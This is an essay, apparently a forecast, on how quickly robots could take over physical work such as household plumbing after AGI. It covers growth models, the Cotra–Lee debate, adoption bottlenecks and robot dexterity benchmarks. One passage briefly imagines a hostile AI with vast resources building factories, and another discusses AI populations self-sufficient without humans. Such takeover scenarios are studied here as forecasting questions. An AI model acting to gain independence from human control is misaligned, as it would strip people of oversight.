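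Construction delays reduce growth more when the economy is growing faster. If steel sits in an unfinished building for two years, an economy that doubles every ten months will double more than twice in that time. Some of the steel arrives near the end of the job, though, so the average delay is only about half the construction time. At wartime hours, if buildings take effect after an average of six months and equipment after five weeks, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.66. If the delays are two years for buildings and six months for equipment, it falls to 0.46, a doubling time of a year and a half.

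Metal scarcity matters little in Binder's model. Mining copper, the worst case among the major metals, would take perhaps twice as much capital per tonne in an economy five times today's size, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times today's size would use up most of what remains. Switching everything to solar power with four hours of battery storage lowers the growth rate at wartime hours from 0.79 to 0.45, and switching to nuclear power lowers it to 0.50. The solar figure is optimistic, since Binder agreed with a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* who objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply.

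Energy also provides an independent check on the model. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that an economy can't grow faster than its power sources replace the energy used to build them. A reader of Forethought's note cited a review of studies that found energy payback times of one to four years for existing types of solar panel. With continuous reinvestment, a payback time of one year allows a doubling every 0.7 years at best, and four years allows one every 2.8 years. Binder's solar economy doubles about every year and a half, so it would need panels with a payback time under 2.2 years. Some existing panels meet that requirement, but they leave little room for faster growth without better technology.

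Consumption makes the largest difference at wartime hours, and it depends on choices that production data can't predict. The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of how much people would save when returns are this high, which roughly halves the growth rate. Binder suspects that actual saving would be higher, because a country that reinvested everything would, after two years, have twice the production of a rival that started equal but reinvested only half.

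All of these figures assume the production methods of 2017. Binder later let the methods change, without inventing any new ones, and got doubling times of four to eight months before allowing for consumption. Firms without people need no offices or payroll departments, and in an economy that doubles every year it makes sense to build cheap machines that wear out quickly. Returning to older methods could also speed up growth. The von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because firms have replaced workers with expensive equipment. If robots made labour cheap again, a steel mill with many workers and little machinery would be the better investment. These gains are much less certain than the basic result, since some of them rely on extrapolating ordinary economic estimates to prices far outside the data.

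### Getting there from today's economy

Even with a doubling time of a year, output might not double in the first year, because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries. Suppose that in the invented economy the machine makers had only $30 of the $140 of machines, and other industries had the rest. The machine makers could make only $50 of new machines a year. After replacing the $14 that wear out, the stock would grow by 26% a year at first instead of 61%, and correcting the imbalance would take time.

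Binder first looks at a simple version of this transition. Investors put a share *s* of the existing economy's yearly output into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate *g*. If *c* is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, the automated sector matches the old economy, and total output has doubled, after

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gc*/*s*)

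The share invested appears inside the logarithm, so even a very large change in it has a modest effect on the wait. The growth rate also appears outside the logarithm and matters much more. With $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the formula gives these waiting times in years:

| Share of output invested | Growth rate 0.6 | Growth rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1.3% | 8.2 | 14.2 |
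| 0.13% | 12.1 | 21.8 |

Investing 13% would mean redirecting everything that American private investors now spend on buildings, equipment and housing. If they invested a hundredth of that, the wait would grow by less than eight years at the faster growth rate, because the automated sector would soon supply most of its own capital. So even if investors were timid, the lag should still be about a decade rather than a century, provided the automated sector can run without outside help. If it can't, the exponential growth that the formula is based on would never start.

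In a fuller model, Binder looks for the fastest way for 71 industries to reach the new mix while people consume as much as they do now. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes far less of them than rapid growth requires. Of the industries that growth depends on, electricity and other utilities grow the slowest, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses them as the best single proxy for the size of the whole economy.

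| Assumptions | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Wartime hours | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Wartime hours, half of output saved, half-year construction delay | 4.3 | 6.6 |

In every case the second doubling is much quicker than the first, because by then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. If only 30% of output is saved and construction takes a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. With wartime working hours, the number of robots grows from almost none to about 20 million around year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder concludes that total production would take several years to double, and that the economy could be many times its present size within a decade or so.

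The model leaves out any period in which investors hesitate or builders are still learning how to use robots, so it is probably too fast in the early years. But it could also be too slow, because companies are likely to build many robots and factories before AGI arrives.

Twenty million robots would be more than enough to do plumbing repairs in the world's richest countries, but in Binder's model the fastest-growing economy uses them to make machinery, metals and more factories. Binder notes that this growth does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Nor does it depend on replacing household plumbers. The economy could double several times while people still did most household repairs. Binder expects that in the early years goods will become more expensive, as investors bid for machines and construction workers, and that more people will plausibly work in factories.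 This competition for workers would draw plumbers from homes to building sites, where AI-directed labour would be most valuable.

### Whether the work can be automated at all

Vasco Grilo, who writes about forecasting and AI risk, raised the main objection when introducing an interview with Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Grilo wrote that the analyses "show an industrial explosion is possible, but say very little about its likelihood". The equations assume that robots can do everything people do in those 398 industries. Data on steel and cement can't show whether the robots will keep breaking down or be unable to do the awkward jobs.

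Binder largely accepts this, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which "may be right" but is a prediction about technology. This seems a fair description of the model, which removes one common reason for expecting a lag of decades, the idea that physical industry can't expand that fast, but doesn't address doubts about reliability and dexterity. Binder argues separately that AGI could run robots, based mostly on what people can already do with remote-controlled machines.

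Binder argues that if robots could do nearly all tasks, the people freed from those tasks could do the few that remained. If people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate the remaining tasks.

The arithmetic is right if workers can move freely. But the last tasks might need skills that take years to learn, or might arise in places where few people live, and then the shortage would come sooner. AI direction could help, but it would have to work much better than it did for the beginners in Hong and colleagues' study. A bigger difficulty in forecasting plumbing is that the stubborn tasks could easily include repairs in old houses, where every job is different and the pipes are behind a wall. Binder can treat the stubborn tasks as a detail because they hardly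 slow the growth of industry.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested another possible bottleneck, that the most advanced computer chips might be the hardest thing to double every year. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted to not having looked in detail, and said that a shortage could be hidden inside a larger industry. This is a real limitation of the method, which divides the economy into only 71 industries. Another reader asked who would buy all this output. Demand should be sufficient for at least the first few doublings. By Binder's estimate, giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, and governments could find military uses for the rest.

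Binder is least convincing about how long buyers would take to adopt the machines. Binder argues that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years of slow adoption are "a rounding error." That comparison is reasonable for estimating when the industrial explosion will happen. But the lag is measured from AGI's arrival, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the arrival date. A few years of slow adoption could be as long as the whole build-up of robot production.

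## The view that it would take decades

Binder's growth rates apply once robots can do nearly all physical work at a reasonable cost. Timothy B. Lee thinks reaching that point could take decades. He has long covered self-driving cars and sidewalk delivery robots, and has concluded that such machines always take longer than people expect. A 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine Asterisk contains most of the case for a long lag, along with Cotra's answers.

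### A world that could run without people

The debate was about a milestone that *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) had proposed in January. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house them. As ores or energy sources ran short, the AIs would have to find new ones, which would eventually require new science.

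Cotra thinks such a population will more likely than not exist within ten years, and says it might take only five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does.

A robot plumber is a much easier target than self-sufficient AI, which would need no human help anywhere in its supply chain. A plumbing firm's robots could run on chips that human technicians made in Taiwan, go to a human mechanic when they broke, and still do every plumbing job in the city. But adoption is harder in household plumbing, which has none of the AI industry's advantages. Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would probably delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. That industry likes new technology, has few regulations and doesn't sell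 mainly to consumers, and AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers.

Lee's median of 50 years includes the wait for AGI, so the lag it implies is less than 50 years. According to Cotra, he had said that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. If it did, his median would imply a lag of about 40 years. However, robot plumbers could arrive before the milestone he was forecasting.

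Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots. Going from a thousand robots to 100 million takes nearly 17 doublings, so his estimate implies a doubling every 7 to 14 months. Davidson and Hadshar's estimated doubling time of about a year falls within that range. At Lee's pace, there would be a million robots after 6 to 12 years. He therefore doesn't disagree much with the previous section's estimates of how fast the number of robots could grow. His forecast is longer mostly because of the years he expects it to take to develop that prototype.

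### Bodies that wear out

Lee doubts that such a robot is close, mainly because of durability. He says the human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years, partly because it heals, while a prototype robot costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. Lee compares the problem to flight, where engineers have outdone birds in some ways but can't build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. If robots need technology as different from today's as a bird is from an aircraft, he thinks it could take decades to develop, although smart enough AI would probably "figure something out".

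How often a robot breaks down has a large effect on the cost of its work. Suppose a robot works 20 hours a day and each breakdown costs $3,000 in parts, transport and labour. If it breaks down every week, repairs add about $21 to the cost of each working hour, roughly the hourly wage of an American manual worker. If it breaks down once a year, they add about 40 cents.

Cotra thinks poor control software is more likely to be the main obstacle than poor bodies, a disagreement discussed in the next section. She also asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee said that manufacturing and cost become very predictable once production is growing, but that repairability doesn't. He compared repairability to the software of the driverless-car company Waymo, which handled 99% of cases long before anyone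 could say when it would handle 99.99%.

Cotra and Lee didn't settle the question of durability, but Lee made a concession that weakens his argument. He said that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with ones that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. The same could be true of a much larger fleet. If a robot fails after 140 hours and another robot needs 14 hours to fix it, repairs take up a tenth of the fleet's working time. That is tolerable if parts are cheap, because AI that can run robots also makes repair labour cheap. Poor durability would then raise the price of robot work without ruling it out. For a plumber's customers, the bigger problem would be a robot that breaks down during a job, while the water is off and the floor is up.

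### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects that for many tasks robots will do 99% of the work and a person will have to be on site to do the rest. His examples include climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables. Because these tasks are spread around the world, a small group of people couldn't do them all. If a mine in Chile needs a human for one awkward job, someone has to be there to do it. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots, and Lee thought it would take far more, possibly tens or hundreds of millions.

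Lee does think that AI could direct these people through cameras and earpieces, and that a society could run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost.

Cotra expects physical automation to follow the pattern of cognitive automation, with specialised machines taking the easier tasks and general-purpose robots doing the rest. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, she points out, but models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, when companies trained them on a very broad range of text. This comparison gives some reason to expect that one robot could learn many trades. It doesn't address Lee's point about distance, because a robot has to travel, while a language model can reach every office over the internet.

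How often a plumbing robot would need human help depends heavily on how its failures are distributed. Suppose a repair has 50 steps and the robot has a 99% chance of completing each one. If the failures are independent, it completes about 60% of jobs (0.99^50) without help, and a person has to visit the other 40%. If the difficult steps are concentrated in old houses with unusual pipework, far fewer jobs need a visit.

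In either case, the difficulty of automating the last 1% of work is a much weaker argument for a long delay in plumbing than in self-sufficient AI. Lee pictures automation taking over 95–99% of a person's job, with people hired to do the rest. AI would not be self-sufficient while it still needed those people. But robots would already have reached the most demanding of the three milestones, doing 95% of plumbing hours, unless the human helpers spent a lot of time travelling and waiting.

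### Cheaper machines than a humanoid

Lee also argues that companies won't want humanoids for most tasks. A simpler robot can often do 90% of the work while being cheaper, tougher and easier to repair, and a person can put a box of parts next to it so it doesn't have to walk. He therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time.

Cotra would like someone to map every step in producing AI, from power stations to chip plants, and track how many people each step needs. She is less interested in the shape of the robots. If those numbers fell quickly, specialised robots could account for much of the fall.

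Lee's argument is strong for factories, where the work can be brought to the machine. A robot plumber has to go to the leak, so it needs a body that can get through an ordinary house and reach behind the toilet. Specialised machines could still delay robot plumbers by reducing the market for humanoids. If they took nine-tenths of the sales humanoids would otherwise have had, humanoid production would be about 3.3 doublings behind. If cost falls 20% with each doubling, each humanoid would cost about twice as much at any given time as it would have without that competition. With production doubling every year, catching up would take a little over three years, which is a substantial delay but far short of decades.

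Lee told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The recent growth in humanoid production is evidence against his view, though it began from a very low level. He would also watch cost and repairability, since even a large number of robots wouldn't replace many people if they spent half their time being repaired.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

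Lee's last argument is about tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't put into words. He imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

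Cotra and Lee discussed two ways that AI could get around this. Companies could train AI on the work, since replacing these specialists would be profitable, or AI could become so good at learning that it would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wondered whether automating a chip plant would be that profitable. It would save salaries, but he guessed that most routine work there was already automated and that the remaining people were needed when something broke. Cotra replied that chipmakers were already struggling to meet demand from AI companies, so anything that helped expand production would be worth a lot of money.

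The thought experiment is harsher than real automation would be, because the specialists wouldn't vanish. They could answer questions and wear cameras while they worked, as the plumbers employed by the AI lab offering free repairs already do. Getting their knowledge could still take time. *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's summary in Second Thoughts of the case for slow change, notes that companies keep much valuable knowledge as trade secrets, and privacy and security rules limit what AI can learn from the rest.

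Plumbing should be easier to learn than chipmaking in this respect. Huge numbers of people know how to free a seized valve, and an AI company needs to persuade only some of them to demonstrate it. Robot plumbers would need chips too, but people could keep making them for as long as necessary, since only a self-sufficient AI would have to do without human chipmakers.

### Organisations that change slowly

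Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also expect change to take decades, but they put more emphasis on organisations than on machines. Their April 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They divide the process into four stages:

- invention, when researchers develop new methods;
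- innovation, when companies turn the methods into products;
- adoption, when people and firms decide to use the products;
- diffusion, when organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them.

For a robot plumber, invention might produce a better control program, and innovation might produce a machine that can replace a boiler. Adoption begins when a plumbing firm buys one. Diffusion includes everything that then has to change in and around the firm, such as how it schedules vans, who pays for a flooded kitchen and how an inspector checks a robot's work. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the early stages depend on lessons from the later ones. For example, a manufacturer can't learn how its robot fails in real houses until households use it.

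Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that effects would be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because many of the limits are outside the AI system. One example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Another, from a talk by Narayanan in the same newsletter, is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training as radiologists, because software would do better within five years. Forecasters instead expected the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan couldn't identify any particular ability that explained this, and suggested that a job may be more than a collection of tasks.

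*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying official software, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two figures measure different things, which is much of why arguments about adoption are hard to settle.

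Both sides could be right about plumbing, but at different milestones. The boldest firms and customers will determine when a robot does its first paid job, while the cautious ones will have much more influence on when robots do 95% of plumbing hours. A doctor can try a chatbot in secret at almost no cost, whereas a plumbing firm has to buy a robot and send it into a customer's house. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, but thinks AI could help overcome them.

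By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's abilities will. But they criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If AI discovers drugs quickly and clinical trials then take years, they want to know how to make the trials faster.

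How soon robots do plumbing therefore depends partly on policy. A city that worked out in advance how to test and insure robot plumbers could have them sooner than one that waited until a robot had flooded a home. This also makes the forecast harder to check, because faster adoption than expected could mean either that the bottlenecks were weak or that people had worked hard to remove them.

### A distant AGI and a slow response to it

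Someone who expects a long wait for robot plumbers may think that AGI is far off, that physical work would follow it slowly, or both. A later AGI doesn't lengthen the lag and could shorten it, because robots would have more time to improve and their users more time to adapt before it arrives. If robots will do half of plumbing hours in 2060 regardless of AI progress, the lag would be 30 years with AGI in 2030 and 10 years with AGI in 2050.

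Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use is about slow physical change. It is harder to tell how much of the delay Narayanan and Kapoor expect is physical. Their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, discusses "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it to come out of a laboratory, because they think building it would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

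If they are right, organisations would have spent years adapting to weaker systems by the time strong AGI existed, so the remaining lag might be fairly short. They agree that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Although their essay is one of the best-known arguments for slow change, it therefore gives little support to the specific forecast that AGI will come soon and robots will follow decades later. They have said that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, but that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

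### If superintelligence arrives anyway

Superintelligence would weaken the argument from tacit knowledge the most, because that argument is about how hard physical skills are to learn. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that once AIs do AI research better without people than with them, they will be able to learn physical skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Automating the production of AI would then mainly require installing it in enough places and making enough actuators, the motors and other parts that move a robot. But Lee expects those steps to take a decade or two, so his estimate might not change much even if Cotra is right about learning.

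Lee's point about cheaper machines would still fully apply, since a cheap robot would be preferable to an expensive one even for a superintelligence, but it matters least for plumbing. His worry about durability would partly apply. Better designs could fail less often, but someone would still have to run the robots long enough to find out. Distance would become less of a problem as robots became more numerous, because a second robot could go where a human helper would have gone.

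Opinions differ most about how quickly organisations would adopt AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes two camps. One expects very capable AI to adapt itself to each workplace and solve its own deployment problems, while competition pushes organisations to adopt it. The other expects approval, liability, reorganisation and infrastructure to delay adoption however capable the AI is.

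"However capable" seems too strong. Much of the delay with earlier technologies came from people having to redesign their work, and a robot that could arrive in a van, use ordinary tools and follow spoken instructions would require less redesign. But some delays come from decisions people keep for themselves. In an older exchange with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee imagined a hostile AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It would still need a permit for a large factory, and officials would want to meet the chief executive. If it moved to a deserted island instead, it might spend years building ports and airports first.

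An AI would have a much easier time automating physical work if governments wanted to help it, and military or commercial rivalry could give them good reasons to hurry. Households face no such rivalry, so a family whose usual plumber does good work has little reason to try a robot unless it is much cheaper or the plumber can't come for several days.

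## Are robot bodies or robot minds the obstacle?

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots mainly lack good control software or good bodies, and the answer could change the lag by years. If existing bodies could do a plumber's work with better control software, AGI would provide it, and owners could install it on every robot within days. If the bodies can't do the work, someone has to invent better ones, build prototypes and test them until they break. Kokotajlo estimates a lag of about a year and Binder several years, both assuming that control is most of what is missing, while Lee assumes it isn't and estimates a longer lag.

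Hardware and software problems are hard to separate, because weak software also holds back hardware. Binder points out that companies have had little reason to build a body that no software could use. Engineers may therefore be able to build better robot bodies than today's, but they would still have to build them once the software arrived.

### A leak behind a wall

Suppose a pinhole in a copper pipe behind the plasterboard has left a brown stain on a living-room wall below a bathroom. The table splits the repair into nine steps and rates how much each depends on thought, reach into an awkward space, force and touch. A filled circle means the step depends heavily on that factor, and an open circle means it depends on it somewhat. The ratings are rough, and a plumber might change several of them.

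| Step | Thought | Reach | Force | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the leak | ● | ○ | | |
| Close the stop valve and drain the pipe | ○ | ● | ● | ● |
| Choose where to open the wall and cut it | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| Expose the pipe and find the hole | ○ | ● | | ● |
| Cut out the damaged length | | ● | ● | ○ |
| Clean and dry the cut ends | | ● | ○ | ● |
| Join in a new piece | ○ | ● | ● | ○ |
| Refill the pipe and test it under pressure | ● | | | ○ |
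| Patch the wall | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |

Tracing the leak is mostly reasoning. Water can run along a joist and drip metres from the hole, so the plumber has to infer the source from the stain, the layout of the pipes and whether the meter keeps turning with every tap closed. AGI could do this from photographs and a few questions to the householder. It could also judge the pressure test by whether the gauge holds steady and the joint stays dry.

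The middle of the job, by contrast, depends on touch and on working in tight spaces. A stop valve that nobody has turned for 20 years may have seized, and a plumber can feel whether it is starting to move or the spindle is about to snap. To cut the pipe, the plumber has to pass a cutter all the way round it, perhaps with two centimetres between the pipe and the brick. For solder to hold, the pipe ends must be clean and dry all the way round, including at the back, where the plumber can't see.

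AGI would immediately supply everything in the first column. Force alone isn't a problem either, since machines can easily be stronger than people. But five of the nine steps need a hand to reach into a tight space, and each of those five also needs either considerable force or a good sense of touch.

### How much physical work needs hands

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder estimated how common this sort of work is in physical production. Binder again used the input-output tables to model an economy, mostly heavy industry, in which chips and robots do all the work. To find out what people in its trades do, Binder used O*NET, an American database that lists the activities in each occupation. Binder then weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorted the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

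| What the work needs | Share of all work |
|---|---|
| No body, because the task disappears or a remote worker could do it | 53% |
| Operating a machine such as a car or crane | 6% |
| Perception, such as reading an instrument or judging a part | 8% |
| Manual skill in factories | 16.5% |
| Manual skill in the field, mostly outdoors | 10.5% |
| Manual skill in maintenance and repair | 6% |

The last three rows divide the 33% of work that needs movement and dexterity. Factory work is the easiest, because the owner can arrange the building, parts and lighting to suit the machine. Field work varies more and exposes the machine to weather, but much of it is coarse and the pieces are large. Repair is the hardest because, as with the leak behind the wall, breakdowns don't follow a routine, surrounding objects limit access to the broken part, and the space is often cramped.

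These shares are encouraging about whether factories could build more factories, but much less so about whether robots could soon repair household plumbing. The modelled economy contains very little household repair, so the 6% is mostly the upkeep of industrial plant. For a plumber who does repairs, that category is most of the job. The weighting may also make work that needs no body look more common than it is, because it counts the people who do an activity rather than the hours they spend on it, so a plumber's ten minutes of invoicing could count as much as a morning of pipework.

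### What a crude hand can do

Binder thinks existing robot bodies, or modest improvements on them, could do most of this work if something intelligent controlled them. The most direct evidence comes from teleoperation. In one trial, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset used NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. A failure under remote control is much less informative than a success, because the operator sees through cameras, feels little or nothing and may be clumsy.

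People with limited hand function provide another kind of evidence. A split-hook prosthesis has two rigid fingers that the wearer opens by pulling a cable, and it gives almost no sense of touch. People farm, weld and do construction work with them. Others have permanently numb fingers and learn to guide their hands by eye. Binder also suggests considering how many tasks you could do in mittens. Most would still be possible, though slow.

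These cases show that an intelligent user can do a lot with a poor gripper, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of the body. Someone with a hook still has a shoulder that feels the tension in the cable, a torso to brace with and, in many cases, another hand. Binder accepts that no robot arm yet combines the strength, precision and give of a human one.

The demonstrations also leave out much of what plumbers do. Binder found humanoids doing many light household tasks but no forceful ones, and none used power tools. Binder attributes this to what companies want to sell, since a home robot has to be safe before it is strong, and industrial arms can already lift up to 2,300 kg. That seems right, but a robot plumber would need to be strong enough to free a seized valve, light enough to climb the stairs and safe near a toddler. Each of these qualities exists now, but in different machines.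 Combining them still has to be done, though it is probably ordinary engineering, as Binder says.

A robot could push harder if it clamped itself to a joist or a heavy wheeled base. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free.

### The case for touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that human skill depends on senses that robots don't have. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Their four types respond to different combinations of steady pressure, changing pressure and area. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

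Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table and took four times as long.

Companies hope that robots will learn dexterity from huge amounts of data, as AI learned to handle speech, images and text. Brooks's deeper objection is that engineers already knew how to record those signals and reduce them to what mattered, because people had spent generations sending speech, pictures and writing to one another. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Training on videos of hands leaves out the forces, which he thinks are essential. He expects that it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

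Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids, so he has a stake in the question. He has also visited well over 100 factories and sold them thousands of robots, and few people who disagree with him have that much experience.

The match experiment supports him less than it first seems to, because the woman did light the match with numb fingers, in about 28 seconds. A robot plumber that took four times as long as a person could still be worth hiring if it were cheap. Numbness matters more when a fumble does damage, such as snapping a valve spindle.

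His claim about sensors is also weakening. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a robot hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with over 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, about as many as a human fingertip has. It can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, the weight of half a gram. Having that many sensors doesn't guarantee a working sense of touch, and a plumber's fingers have to survive grit, hot pipes and years of knocks. But the lack of data now looks like a bigger problem than the lack of sensors.

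### Holson's challenges

One of Brooks's colleagues, Benjie Holson, unintentionally set up a test of Brooks's argument in September 2025 when he posted *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 everyday tasks for robots. He chose tasks that he thought would require more than the existing approach, which used cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch. They included spreading peanut butter, turning a sock inside out and unlocking a door with a key. He expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half.

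The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson had assumed that the key and peanut butter tasks would require force sensing, but learned on a visit to the company that its robots had none. Instead, the software estimates force from wrist-camera images of the rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing under the knife.

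Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company trained its existing robot-control model further on each task, usually with less than nine hours of data. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. They missed two of the five gold medals, both because of the gripper, which was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. In these tests, better control achieved nearly everything the robots' bodies allowed, and the remaining problems needed small changes to the hardware.

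This is strong evidence that robots need touch less often than Brooks expected, but it doesn't show that they can do without it in general. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail.

He then set 15 harder challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several are closer to plumbing, because they need strength, speed or whole-body movement. A robot has to hammer a nail flush with the wood, put a fitted sheet on a bed, and carry a bag of rubbish through a door and down some steps. It is allowed ten times as long as a person, so it has 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover. Some of the original tasks remained unclaimed, including peeling the orange by hand. When Binder wrote Part 5 in 2026, the harder set had still not been done.

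Holson used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He gives reliability and safety as the main reasons it could still take that long.

### Work that nobody can see

Using a camera to watch a robot's rubber fingers bend works only when the fingers are in view. A plumber tightening a nut behind a basin often can't see the nut or the spanner. The Robot Report notes that people can handle many objects in the dark, using touch and their sense of where their limbs are.

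Binder agrees that this is where automation may lag longest. The examples in Part 5 are industrial, such as connectors behind flanges and fasteners inside cabinets, but working on a pipe in a wall is much the same. Binder guesses that if everything had to be automated today, machines couldn't do a few percent of all work, mainly blind work, the most dexterous handling and routing floppy things such as cables.

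A robot has some options that a plumber doesn't. It could look behind a pipe with a pea-sized camera on a flexible stalk while its hands worked, or hold a light with a third arm. It can also estimate how hard it is pushing from the current in its motors, which would help with a stiff valve, although friction in the gears makes the estimate less accurate.

Failing that, the robot can make a bigger hole. Opening half a metre of plasterboard instead of 15 centimetres would bring most of the leak repair into view, but would leave a larger hole to patch. That is reasonable in a painted living room, but a poor choice behind a tiled shower, and it may be impossible where a pipe runs through concrete.

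Blind work therefore seems unlikely to delay the first paid job by much, because the company can choose a leak that its robot can see. It matters much more for when robots do 95% of plumbing hours, since they would then have to take on the jobs involving showers and concrete too.

### What robots can do at the end of 2026

*Where Autonomy Works*, a February study for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), rated robots on 14 tasks. All three navigation tasks had reached commercial use or real-world trials. Of the 11 object-handling tasks, only picking varied items in a warehouse had reached either stage. Three more worked reasonably well in laboratories: sorting packages, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. The other seven had serious limitations or had barely begun.

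The task most similar to fixing the leak was connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and it is hard to see. No robot had attempted the whole job. Robots could insert plugs into accessible sockets, and the Chinese battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability for humanoids doing this with flexible cables on a production line. Furniture assembly was further behind. In the best demonstration, a robot held the planks while a person drove all the screws.

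Rivière and Denain found that the main bottleneck was transfer, meaning the ability to cope with objects and places that a robot hasn't trained on. They thought speed mattered less, though robots were usually three to ten times slower than people. A robot needs little transfer in a warehouse that looks the same every day, but it would need much more to do plumbing, because plumbers rarely work in the same cupboard twice.

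In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that robots fail at 88% of household tasks. Robot control has improved a great deal since then, mostly in the last three months.

The clearest example comes from Ember-0, a test in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 量子位, gives the results for two versions of OpenAI's general-purpose model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The new version could tie a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks no model had managed before. Robots had failed all 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt.

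With the same tasks and the same type of robot, a new controller more than doubled the success rate. The arms had therefore already been good enough for those tasks, though anyone watching the 143 failures could easily have blamed the grippers.

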